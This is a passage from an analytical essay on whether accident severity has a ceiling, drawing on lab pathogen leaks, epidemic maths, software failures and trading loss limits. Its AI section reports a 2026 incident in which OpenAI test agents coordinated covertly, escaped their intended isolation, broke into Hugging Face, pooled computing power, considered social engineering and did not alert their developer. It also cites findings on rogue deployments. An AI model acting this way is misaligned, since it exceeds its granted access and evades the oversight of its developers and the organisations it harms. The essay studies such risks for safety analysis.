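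Some pathogens don't spread between people, and an accidental release of one is much like a chlorine leak. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identifies 77 people who fell ill, 66 of whom died. Nearly all those whose whereabouts were known had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the facility to the edge of the city. Livestock died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

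Nobody caught the disease from another person, so the formula for a poison applies. Estimates of the amount released range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. Under the assumptions behind them, this amounts to between about half a million and 13 million lethal doses, or at least 7,500 for every person who died. The cloud thinned as it drifted, and in a workshop nearly three kilometres away only about 2 percent of the 450 workers fell ill. The wind seldom blew from the same direction during the rest of April, and on another day the cloud might have crossed much more of a city of 1.2 million people.

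An accident of this kind can still affect many people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 accident in which a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, leaked the bacterium that causes brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. Of 68,571 people tested, 10,528 were positive, though officials reported no deaths.

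### Smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and influenza

In August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox, a photographer named Janet Parker fell ill with the disease in Birmingham, England. She worked at the university's medical school, one floor above a smallpox laboratory. Doctors took 13 days to recognise her illness. Health officials then traced, vaccinated and monitored about 290 contacts. Parker died. Her mother, the only other person infected, recovered. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, credited the tracing and vaccination with preventing a much wider spread. How the virus reached Parker is still unexplained.

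Twelve years earlier, another photographer who worked in the same studio had caught smallpox, possibly by the same route. According to *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter in a history of the disease's eradication, that outbreak grew to 72 cases. Both outbreaks seem to have begun with one infected person, yet the earlier one was 36 times as large. The 1966 virus was a milder form that killed nobody, and doctors often mistook it for chickenpox. More than two months passed before anyone diagnosed smallpox.

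At Pirbright in southern England, the uncertainty is about the quantity of virus. Foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on nearby farms in August 2007. Two organisations on the Pirbright site worked with the strain responsible: a vaccine manufacturer that used 10,000 litres of it and a research institute that used tiny amounts. *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2008) compared virus genomes from the farms and concluded that a single release had caused the whole outbreak, but that either organisation's virus could have been the source. (Some of the team worked at the institute.) The size of the outbreak doesn't identify the source either, because a trace of virus could have started it as well as a tankful.

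The disease infected 278 animals on eight premises, and officials had 1,578 animals killed to stop it. Cottam and colleagues put the cost at more than £100 million, while Dhawan and colleagues put it at £200 million.

In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world. That subtype had vanished from humans in 1957, and the virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024) concludes that this one had been stored and that it escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed this.

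*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* (2011) disputes that a leak is the only explanation. It argues that the institution responsible would have admitted a leak by now, which is a weak argument because Soviet and Russian leaders took 13 years to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk. Its better argument is that one gene resembled that of a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture, which could have formed naturally or artificially. A leak of a stored virus still seems the most likely explanation. If so, the pandemic may have begun with one infected worker or with a whole group of vaccine volunteers, and its eventual size doesn't show which.

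### The final-size equation

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people who catch a disease from one infected person when nobody is immune yet. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect.

Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, show how to work out the share of a population, z, that eventually catches the disease:

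1. In a population of N people, zN catch it.
2. Each of them transmits it R times on average, which makes R × zN transmissions. Those that reach someone who has already had the disease have no effect.
3. That is an average of Rz transmissions for each member of the population.
4. If these fall at random, a share exp(−Rz) of people receive none. They are the people who escape the disease, so this share must equal 1 − z.

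This gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

We can solve the equation by guessing a value for z, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. With R = 1.5 and a first guess of 1, the successive values are 0.78, 0.69, 0.64 and so on, settling at 0.58.

| R | Share of the population that catches the disease |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
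| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The number of people infected at the start does not appear in the equation. Strictly, it should, because those people didn't catch the disease from anyone in the population. If they make up a share i of the population, the equation becomes:

z = 1 − (1 − i) × exp(−Rz)

For a city of a million people and R = 1.5, the difference is tiny:

| People infected at the start | Total infected if the epidemic takes off |
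|---|---|
| 1 | 583,000 |
| 100 | 583,000 |
| 10,000 | 594,000 |

Starting with ten thousand times as many cases raises the total number of cases by only 2 percent, but it makes the epidemic happen sooner. If each case infects two others on average (R = 2), one case takes about ten rounds of infection to become a thousand, so officials have about ten fewer rounds to respond to an outbreak that starts with a thousand cases.

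The equation assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, that all are equally susceptible, and that R stays constant. Real populations are less uniform, so the equation describes a school or a town better than it describes the world.

### Most introductions fizzle out

The starting quantity also affects whether there is an epidemic at all. In a simple branching model, an infected person either recovers or infects someone else first. If R is the average number of infections before recovery, the chance of recovering first is 1 ÷ (1 + R). Otherwise there are two infected people, and both of their chains of infection have to die out. So the chance, q, that one case fails to start an epidemic is:

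q = 1 ÷ (1 + R) + [R ÷ (1 + R)] × q²

When R is above 1, the solution is q = 1 ÷ R. If n people are infected at the start, all n chains have to die out, and the chance of that is (1 ÷ R)ⁿ.

| People infected at the start | Chance of fizzling out if R = 1.5 | If R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% |
| 5 | 13% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.1% |

Reducing the initial cases from two to one therefore lowers the chance of an epidemic far more than reducing them from ten to nine. Roberts and colleagues similarly conclude that border quarantine is unlikely to prevent an epidemic unless almost every infected arrival isolates.

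Uneven spread makes an outbreak more likely to die out. Suppose one person in ten infects 20 others and the rest infect nobody. The average is still two, but nine introductions in ten end with the first case. *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* cites estimates that as few as 2 to 10 percent of people infected with COVID-19 account for up to 80 percent of transmission. Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, which is lower when fewer people do most of the spreading. The simple model above has k = 1. Roberts and colleagues also use k = 0.16, in line with estimates for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003.

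| How much people differ in infectiousness | Chance that one case fizzles out if R = 1.5 | If R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 42% | 20% |
| Moderately (k = 1) | 67% | 50% |
| Greatly (k = 0.16) | 90% | 84% |

Unevenness of this kind doesn't change the final size, which depends only on R. It makes epidemics rarer without making them smaller.

SARS escapes from laboratories fit this pattern. Dhawan and colleagues count six people who caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Five infected nobody else. The sixth, a student in Beijing, started a chain of infection that reached seven more people, one of whom died. In 1976, a new swine influenza spread among people at Fort Dix, an American army base, and then disappeared. According to *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the United States vaccinated 43 million people against it before abandoning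 its programme.

Smallpox provides a larger sample, having entered Europe 34 times between 1959 and 1973, nearly always as a single case. These importations led to 573 cases and 90 deaths. The largest outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972, reached 176 cases, while 14 importations did not spread at all. If everyone had been equally infectious, chance would have left only about one importation without any spread. The importations caused 114 infections in the first round of transmission, an average of just over three each, but seven of them accounted for 91. Some of this variation must reflect circumstances, since about half of those who caught the disease in Europe did so in hospitals or while caring for patients.

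Delay mattered as well:

| Days from first fever to notifying the health service | Importations | Average cases per importation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 16 | 5.4 |
| 8–14 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 15–21 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 22 or more | 5 | 67.8 |

Two outbreaks dominate the average in the last row, so its exact value means little. Recognising the first case quickly did not always keep an outbreak small. In Cardiff, doctors diagnosed the traveller within four days but missed a woman the traveller had infected, and the outbreak reached 47 cases.

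### Stores and seeds

A tank of chlorine is a store, meaning that it is used up as it does harm. Gas that one person inhales cannot poison the next, so M ÷ D is an upper limit on deaths, even if an unrealistically high one. Smallpox virus, like a computer worm, is a seed. Nearly all the virus in an epidemic forms inside the people who catch it, so the amount in the laboratory does not limit the deaths. Those people are in effect an external store that an inventory of the laboratory would leave out.

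The inventory therefore doesn't limit harm when the hazard can multiply after release. Of the two limits in step 1 of the argument, only the one set by the people in range remains, and that range can expand with every new case.

Whether a pathogen behaves as a store or a seed depends partly on where it lands. If R is below 1, n initial cases lead on average to n ÷ (1 − R) cases in total, so the starting quantity matters again:

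| People infected at the start | Average total if R = 0.5 | Average total if R = 0.9 | Total if R = 1.5 and the epidemic takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 583,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 583,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 583,000 |

(The last column again assumes a city of a million people.)

In 1955, about 120,000 doses of polio vaccine in the United States contained live virus, which spread within families but not much further. The virus left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. Fewer contaminated doses would probably have meant proportionately less harm. A vaccination campaign can likewise make the harm from a smallpox release depend more on how much virus escapes, because it can push R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1 without altering the virus.

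### The ceilings that remain

An epidemic can kill at most the number of susceptible people multiplied by the share of cases that are fatal. Smallpox killed 16 percent of the people who caught it in the European outbreaks. In a city of a million people with no immunity, the ceiling would be about 160,000 deaths, and the final-size equation with R = 1.5 would give about 93,000. For a disease that could reach every country, the ceiling would depend on the world's population, the limit that Cirillo and Taleb used and Corral thought too remote.

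Immunity lowers the number of people a released pathogen can infect, because immune people are protected and each case infects fewer others. A pathogen that would spread from each case to three people in a population with no immunity spreads to only one, on average, if two-thirds of people are immune, and a large epidemic cannot start. In the 1977 flu epidemic, people under about 20 were the most affected, presumably because many older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957. Immunity is not permanent, though, and the immune share of the population falls as children are born.

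Precautions can also reduce the toll. In an example from *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, they reduce an R of 1.8 to an effective value of about 1.4, which lowers the share of people who catch the disease from 73 to 52 percent. But precautions and contact tracing are closer to engineered caps than to ceilings, because they work only if people carry them out in time. At Pirbright, officials declared the outbreak over too early and lifted restrictions on moving livestock, and six of the eight infected premises were found after that.

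### Why biosafety rules don't count litres

The Seveso directive sets thresholds in tonnes because a larger chemical stock can usually reach more people. Such a threshold would be pointless for smallpox, since one infected person can start an outbreak. Biosafety rules instead sort pathogens mainly by properties such as how easily they spread, how severe the disease is and whether a vaccine exists, and require stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. By 1978, Britain was already approving laboratories to hold Category A pathogens, its most dangerous group, which included smallpox.

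The right category for a pathogen can change as people's immunity to it changes. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2 influenza by mistake. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples and then recommended stricter containment for the virus. H2N2 had stopped circulating in 1968, and people born since then have no immunity to it. Each year's births therefore increase the maximum severity of an H2N2 accident, much as new houses around the fertiliser depot at West increased the maximum severity of an accident there.

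Quantity still affects how often pathogens escape, because larger volumes and more laboratories create more opportunities. After the Birmingham outbreak, the number of laboratories that kept smallpox virus fell from 13 in 1978 to 7 in 1979. That made another escape less likely, but an escape from any of the remaining seven could have been just as severe.

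## Whether software has a hazard inventory

Step 3 of the argument, that AI systems hold no hazard inventory, runs together four properties. Software stores almost no energy, it is cheap to copy, it can act at a distance, and it can set off stores that belong to someone else. All software has the first two, but the others vary from system to system:

| System | Acts at a distance | Can set off a large external store |
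|---|---|---|
| Solitaire game on a phone | No | No |
| Music-streaming service | Yes | No |
| Valve controller in one chlorine plant, with no outside connection | No | Yes |
| Agent with access to the controls of many plants | Yes | Yes |

A million copies of the solitaire game are about as harmless as one. Easy copying and remote operation matter mainly because they determine how many external stores one accident can involve, and how quickly.

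### A match in a forest

A burning match releases about 1,000 joules. Suppose it falls in a forest with 20 tonnes of dry wood and litter per hectare. At 18 million joules per kilogram, each hectare holds 360 billion joules, or 360 million times as much as the match. We can't predict the size of the fire from the match's energy, because ten matches would start much the same fire and one match dropped in an empty car park would start none.

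A match has a negligible hazard inventory, but the forest it ignites is an external store that limits how severe the fire can be. The fire can burn only the fuel it can reach and kill only the people in its path. An analyst with a map can estimate both, though sparks sometimes cross a road that the analyst took for a boundary.

For software, the equivalent of the map is the system's reach, meaning the external stores, machines and people it can affect through its connections and permissions. A program that can only read a bank's records has a smaller reach than an identical copy that can also move money. The limit on accident severity is therefore a property of each installation rather than of the code.

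*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* proposes something close to a hazard inventory. Its method is to list every target that an AI system controls, then cap the possible harm from each at the most damage a malicious person could do with it. The estimate for a robot vacuum cleaner's movements was $200, enough to cover some toppled furniture or a robot driven down the stairs. A similar robot then got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this was more harm than the method had allowed for.

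The estimate failed because nobody had thought of a person lying on the floor. Engineers made a similar mistake at Oppau, where they knew how much material was in the silo but not that it could explode. A limit on severity based on what a machine can reach is only as reliable as the list of things within its reach, and that list ought to be easier to write for a vacuum cleaner than for most other machines.

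### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

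Investigators later found related faults in the older machine's software, but those faults had injured nobody because the interlocks stopped the beam from doing harm. Neither machine's software itself contained any radiation. The machines differed in how much of the beam a software error could release.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL said an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

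Even so, the severity of these accidents had a low limit. There were only eleven machines and each treated one patient at a time, so if all of them had failed at once, they would have injured eleven patients. Copying the software to more machines raises that limit. If a manufacturer today sent a faulty update to 5,000 connected machines, up to 5,000 patients could receive an overdose in the first round of treatments. Anyone with a list of the machines could still work out the limit.

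According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Such a circuit is valuable because a software error cannot switch it off. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use.

### How far Slammer and NotPetya spread

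A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so worms show how easy copying affects a limit on accident severity. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software, for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infection becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes.

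*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, reaching more than 90 percent of those with the flaw within ten minutes. The number of vulnerable machines then limited its spread, much as the number of susceptible people limits an epidemic in the final-size equation.

Network capacity also slowed the Slammer worm. Early on, each infected machine sent out about 4,000 probes a second in search of others to infect. At that rate 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the total levelled off at a little over 55 million a second because the networks could carry no more. This limit affected the speed of the outbreak much more than its final size. An earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times the count for Slammer.

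The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. An analyst who knew how many machines were infected, but not what they were for, could not have inferred any of these effects.

NotPetya shows how far the losses from malicious software can exceed the harm to the machines themselves. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations by scrambling their data. It reached them through tax software that the Ukrainian government required businesses to use, then spread abroad through the local subsidiaries of global firms. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) puts the damage at about $10 billion. The attack was deliberate, but much of the damage outside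 Ukraine seems to have been unintended.

The number of machines infected is uncertain. Microsoft (2017) found that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the program, and observed infections in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives a total of fewer than 20,000. That looks too low, since the chairman of the shipping company Maersk later said the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs, though some of those may not have been infected. The estimate of losses is also rough. The Irregular Warfare Initiative could find only about $4.9 billion in publicly reported losses.

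Even if 100,000 machines were infected and losses were only $5 billion, the average loss would be $50,000 per machine, far more than a computer costs. The machines mattered because ports, parcel deliveries and drug factories depended on them. Losses also spread to firms that the program never infected. Profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points among customers of the firms it hit, compared with similar companies, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered more. Microsoft could count infected machines, but an analyst estimating the maximum loss would also have needed to know who relied on them.

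### When reach grows during an accident

Slammer could infect only computers with one particular flaw. An AI agent that fails to get in one way can try another. It can also share what it finds with other agents and obtain permissions that nobody meant it to have. These abilities are the best argument that AI differs in kind from the earlier cases, because an analyst's list of what the system can affect may become outdated during the accident.

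Some industrial accidents also spread to further stores of hazardous material, as when fire moved from tank to tank at San Juanico. But a fire spreads to neighbouring tanks, which are marked on a site plan, whereas an agent on the internet can move between organisations that have no obvious connection.

The clearest example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seem to have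 been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), a few of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of what the agents gained access to:

| Date in July 2026 | New access |
|---|---|
| 8 | The internet, which some agents had also reached in earlier runs |
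| 10 | Other people's accounts at Hugging Face |
| 11 | Some of Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Several of its server clusters |
| 19 | Control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters |

If OpenAI had listed on 7 July what the agents could reach, based on the permissions it had granted them, the list would have included almost nothing outside the test. By 19 July, agents had held extensive control over systems at two companies.

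The damage was much smaller than that access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents got into a small number of code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used four accounts on four other services.

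The damage was limited partly because most of the about 17,600 recorded actions failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This reduced the damage but did not set an upper limit on it, because nothing in Hugging Face's systems required the agents to use that mode.

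The size of the July incident does not indicate its limit, because people interrupted it. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI noticed nothing for another week. A security alert on 19 July led it to start shutting down the remaining test runs, and the next day it connected them to the break-in. Slammer's final size does give a good idea of its limit, because it spread until few vulnerable machines were left.

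One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the episode a major warning shot and possibly the last. The episode shows that reach can grow by several steps within days, but it is weaker evidence about how far that growth could go. The counts may also be incomplete, because the outside investigation covered a single week and the researchers relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence.

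### Copies need computers

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of the July agents, so they did not have to copy themselves. To copy itself without help, an AI system would need its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), suitable computers, and a way to keep using those computers after someone noticed.

There is little public evidence on whether current systems could do this. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against attempts to shut them down. This suggests that unauthorised copying is possible but that keeping the copies running is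 harder. However, the assessment came before the July incident, and developers have built more capable models since, so the finding about robustness may already be out of date.

Every copy needs hardware and electricity, as sceptics point out, and this limits large models much more than worms. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on any server with the flaw, whereas the most capable AI models need specialised chips. A data centre with 50 megawatts for its servers could run 200,000 agents at a time if each server used 10 kilowatts and ran 40 agents. The software could easily be copied again, but the extra agent would have no computer to run on unless the others slowed down.

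In July, an individual agent's computing budget proved a weaker limit. Axios reports that the agent that had created the message board was running short of computing power, so it passed its work to another agent that had more left. OpenAI concluded that the agents had pooled computing power across tests it had meant to keep separate. The total hardware still limited the group, but it was far larger than any one agent's share.

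The more serious problem with this reply is that an agent can affect machines it doesn't run on. The July agents worked from computers that OpenAI provided and got into Hugging Face's servers without needing specialised chips there. An agent could also write and release a small program that spreads between ordinary computers, as Slammer did. Hardware therefore limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast they work, but not how much harm a single copy can set off.

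### Physical stores, diversity and disconnection

Another reply is that software cannot poison or blow up anyone without a physical store of hazardous material, such as the chlorine in Arnold and Toner's scenario. Anyone assessing the program that runs a plant with such a store can use the limit on accident severity that engineers have already worked out for the plant.

Worst cases calculated site by site can understate the possible harm when the same software controls many plants. Suppose one supplier's program runs the valves at 200 chlorine sites, each with 4,000 people in range, as in Marshall's layout. No site would report a worst case above 4,000, but a faulty update could open the valves at every site on the same night, putting 800,000 people in range. Seveso's rules on domino effects apply to sites that are close together, and EPA's worst case is based on a single vessel. Both treat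 accidents at distant sites as separate, but shared software can cause them at the same time.

If an AI system works in a laboratory that holds a contagious pathogen, the quantity in the freezer doesn't usefully limit how severe an accident could be. The same is true if a technician makes the mistake, so this is a reason to worry about the laboratory whether or not it uses AI.

Some harm doesn't require a store of anything dangerous. The Iberian blackout killed people by cutting off electricity they depended on, and NotPetya cost billions of dollars without releasing any energy or poison. In cases like these, the maximum harm depends on how many people rely on the service and how long they can manage without it, which is usually harder to establish than the contents of a tank.

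Differences between computer systems can also limit spread. Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft software, and Moore and colleagues think it would probably have been far worse if it had exploited a flaw in more common software. Diversity should also protect against ordinary faults, such as an update that breaks one maker's taxis but leaves other makers' taxis running. Trout and colleagues found that three companies supply the models behind most deployments, which suggests that AI agents have less of this protection than they could.

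Diversity is probably weaker protection against agents that can look for new flaws, since they may find one in an unfamiliar system. The July agents got into systems that different companies had built in different ways, but they failed far more often than they succeeded, so diversity may have slowed them considerably.

Disconnection is more reliable when a machine is actually offline. NotPetya corrupted all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that manage who can log in, except one in Ghana. A power cut had taken that one offline just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief. Microsoft protected its own network by cutting off the whole of Ukraine, and its security chief said that it "had seconds to make the decision" (ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*). Many victims had no time to disconnect. A Cisco researcher quoted by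 InsideHook said that by the time anyone saw the program, the data centre was already gone.

A worm cannot reach a machine with no connection, just as the 2012 cascade did not reach southern India. Cutting a connection during an attack is an engineered cap, and it works only if someone acts quickly enough. OpenAI's test environment was also an engineered cap. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, but their environment was connected to a service that had internet access, so they were never physically disconnected.

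### Persuading people to act

An AI system with no connection to a chemical plant might still talk an employee into opening a chlorine valve. Persuasion extends the system's reach to everything the employee controls, but the valve can release only the chlorine in the tank. Similarly, a false report could start a run on a bank, but depositors cannot withdraw more than they have deposited.

Persuasion makes the reach much harder to list. A company can look up which accounts a program may use, but it has no record of who would believe an email from the program. If the program can write to anyone, the list could include almost anyone with an email address and whatever that person is able to damage. Most attempts at persuasion would fail, but a ceiling has to include even unlikely outcomes. An analyst who counts every possible attempt ends up near the trivial ceiling of everyone alive, and one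 who leaves out the attempts that seem implausible has estimated a maximum credible accident.

The July agents considered this route. Axios reports that one proposed using the access they had gained to contact a real person, but dropped the idea after another objected that this was "social engineering". The exchange shows that an assessment of such agents has to cover the people they can write to as well as the computers they can use. As a single case, it doesn't show how often agents would drop such an idea, or whether the person would have complied.

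Many AI systems can't send messages to strangers. A program that adjusts a furnace, for example, might show a few readings to one operator, and a false temperature could mislead that operator. An analyst can include the operator and everything the operator can do to the furnace in the hazard inventory and still have a short list.

### What remains of step 3

AI accidents can have a ceiling even if AI systems hold no inventory, so the strong version of step 3 is wrong. A match and a power grid hold no inventory worth measuring, yet forest fires and blackouts have limits. Easy copying doesn't remove all limits either. The Slammer worm copied itself faster than any worm before it, but it stopped spreading when it ran out of vulnerable machines.

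The ceiling on the severity of an AI accident depends on what the system can reach, and nobody can list that completely in advance for an agent that can gain new permissions or persuade people. This supports step 4 for agents with broad internet access, because any ceiling an analyst could defend for them would be too high to affect a decision, but it doesn't support step 4 for AI in general. Engineers may be able to quickly calculate a ceiling for the software in a radiotherapy machine or a furnace, provided that its connections don't change.

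The same model can fall into either category, depending on how it is deployed. An operator who runs it on an isolated computer and lets only a few trained reviewers read its output gives it far fewer things to affect than one who connects it to email and a payment system. Kletz advised chemical firms to store less hazardous material, and the closest equivalent for an AI system is to give it fewer connections and permissions.

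## Loss limits built into software

An operator can also leave a program connected and limit how much it can lose. A bank can refuse payments above a daily total, and a stock exchange can stop trading when prices fall too far. An engineered cap like these might do the same job as the physical limit on a chlorine tank if it were reliable enough.

The basic formula is:

largest loss = rate of loss × (time to detect the fault + time to halt it)

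If a preset exposure limit is in place and holds, the largest loss is either that limit or the rate of loss multiplied by the time needed to notice and stop the fault, whichever is smaller. Suppose a faulty program overpays suppliers by $2,000 a minute, and staff need 50 minutes to notice and another ten to stop it. Without a limit, the loss is $120,000. A working limit of $30,000 on the account would stop the payments after 15 minutes.

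To get a ceiling from this formula, an analyst needs the highest rate the system could reach and the longest time a halt could take. Analysts usually know only the averages, and they learn those only after an accident.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error cost it more than $460 million. The order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm, SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened:

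1. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
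4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server. It kept sending out small orders because nothing was counting the shares.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

The loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute, so an automatic halt after one minute would have saved about $450 million. It might have saved slightly more, because only one server was faulty at first. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the other seven, which switched on Power Peg there too.

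Knight had a $2 million exposure limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, a rate that would pass the limit in under a second.

| | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Automatic halt after one minute | about $150 million | about $10 million |
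| $2 million limit connected to the router | $2 million | about $140,000 |

(The last two rows assume that positions grew at the average rate and that Knight lost the same 7 percent of their value.)

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so slow detection was not the main problem. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

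Suppose Knight had installed a one-minute halt that worked 99 times in 100. The average loss from a fault like this would have been about $14.5 million (0.99 × $10 million + 0.01 × $460 million). An insurer setting a premium could treat such a halt as nearly as good as a physical limit. But the halt would not reduce the maximum possible loss, because the one failure in 100 could still cost $460 million or more.

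### The market access rule

Knight's missing limit was already a legal requirement. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* gives the text. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in total for each customer and for the broker itself;
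- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule requires the thresholds to be appropriate but does not set their levels.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later that year, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar gaps in its other systems.

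Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was only slightly more than it had lost in an average minute. The rule probably makes such limits more common, but a legal duty to have a cap is weaker evidence that the cap works than a test would be, and in this case the regulator acted only after the loss.

### Trading halts across the market

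Exchanges have caps of their own, which they call circuit breakers. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, gives the current American thresholds:

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close (Level 1) | 15-minute halt in all shares, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| It falls 13% (Level 2) | Same as Level 1 |
| It falls 20% (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day |
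| A single share reaches the edge of its price band and stays there for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share |

Exchanges set each share's price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way. It is wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares, and for many shares it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

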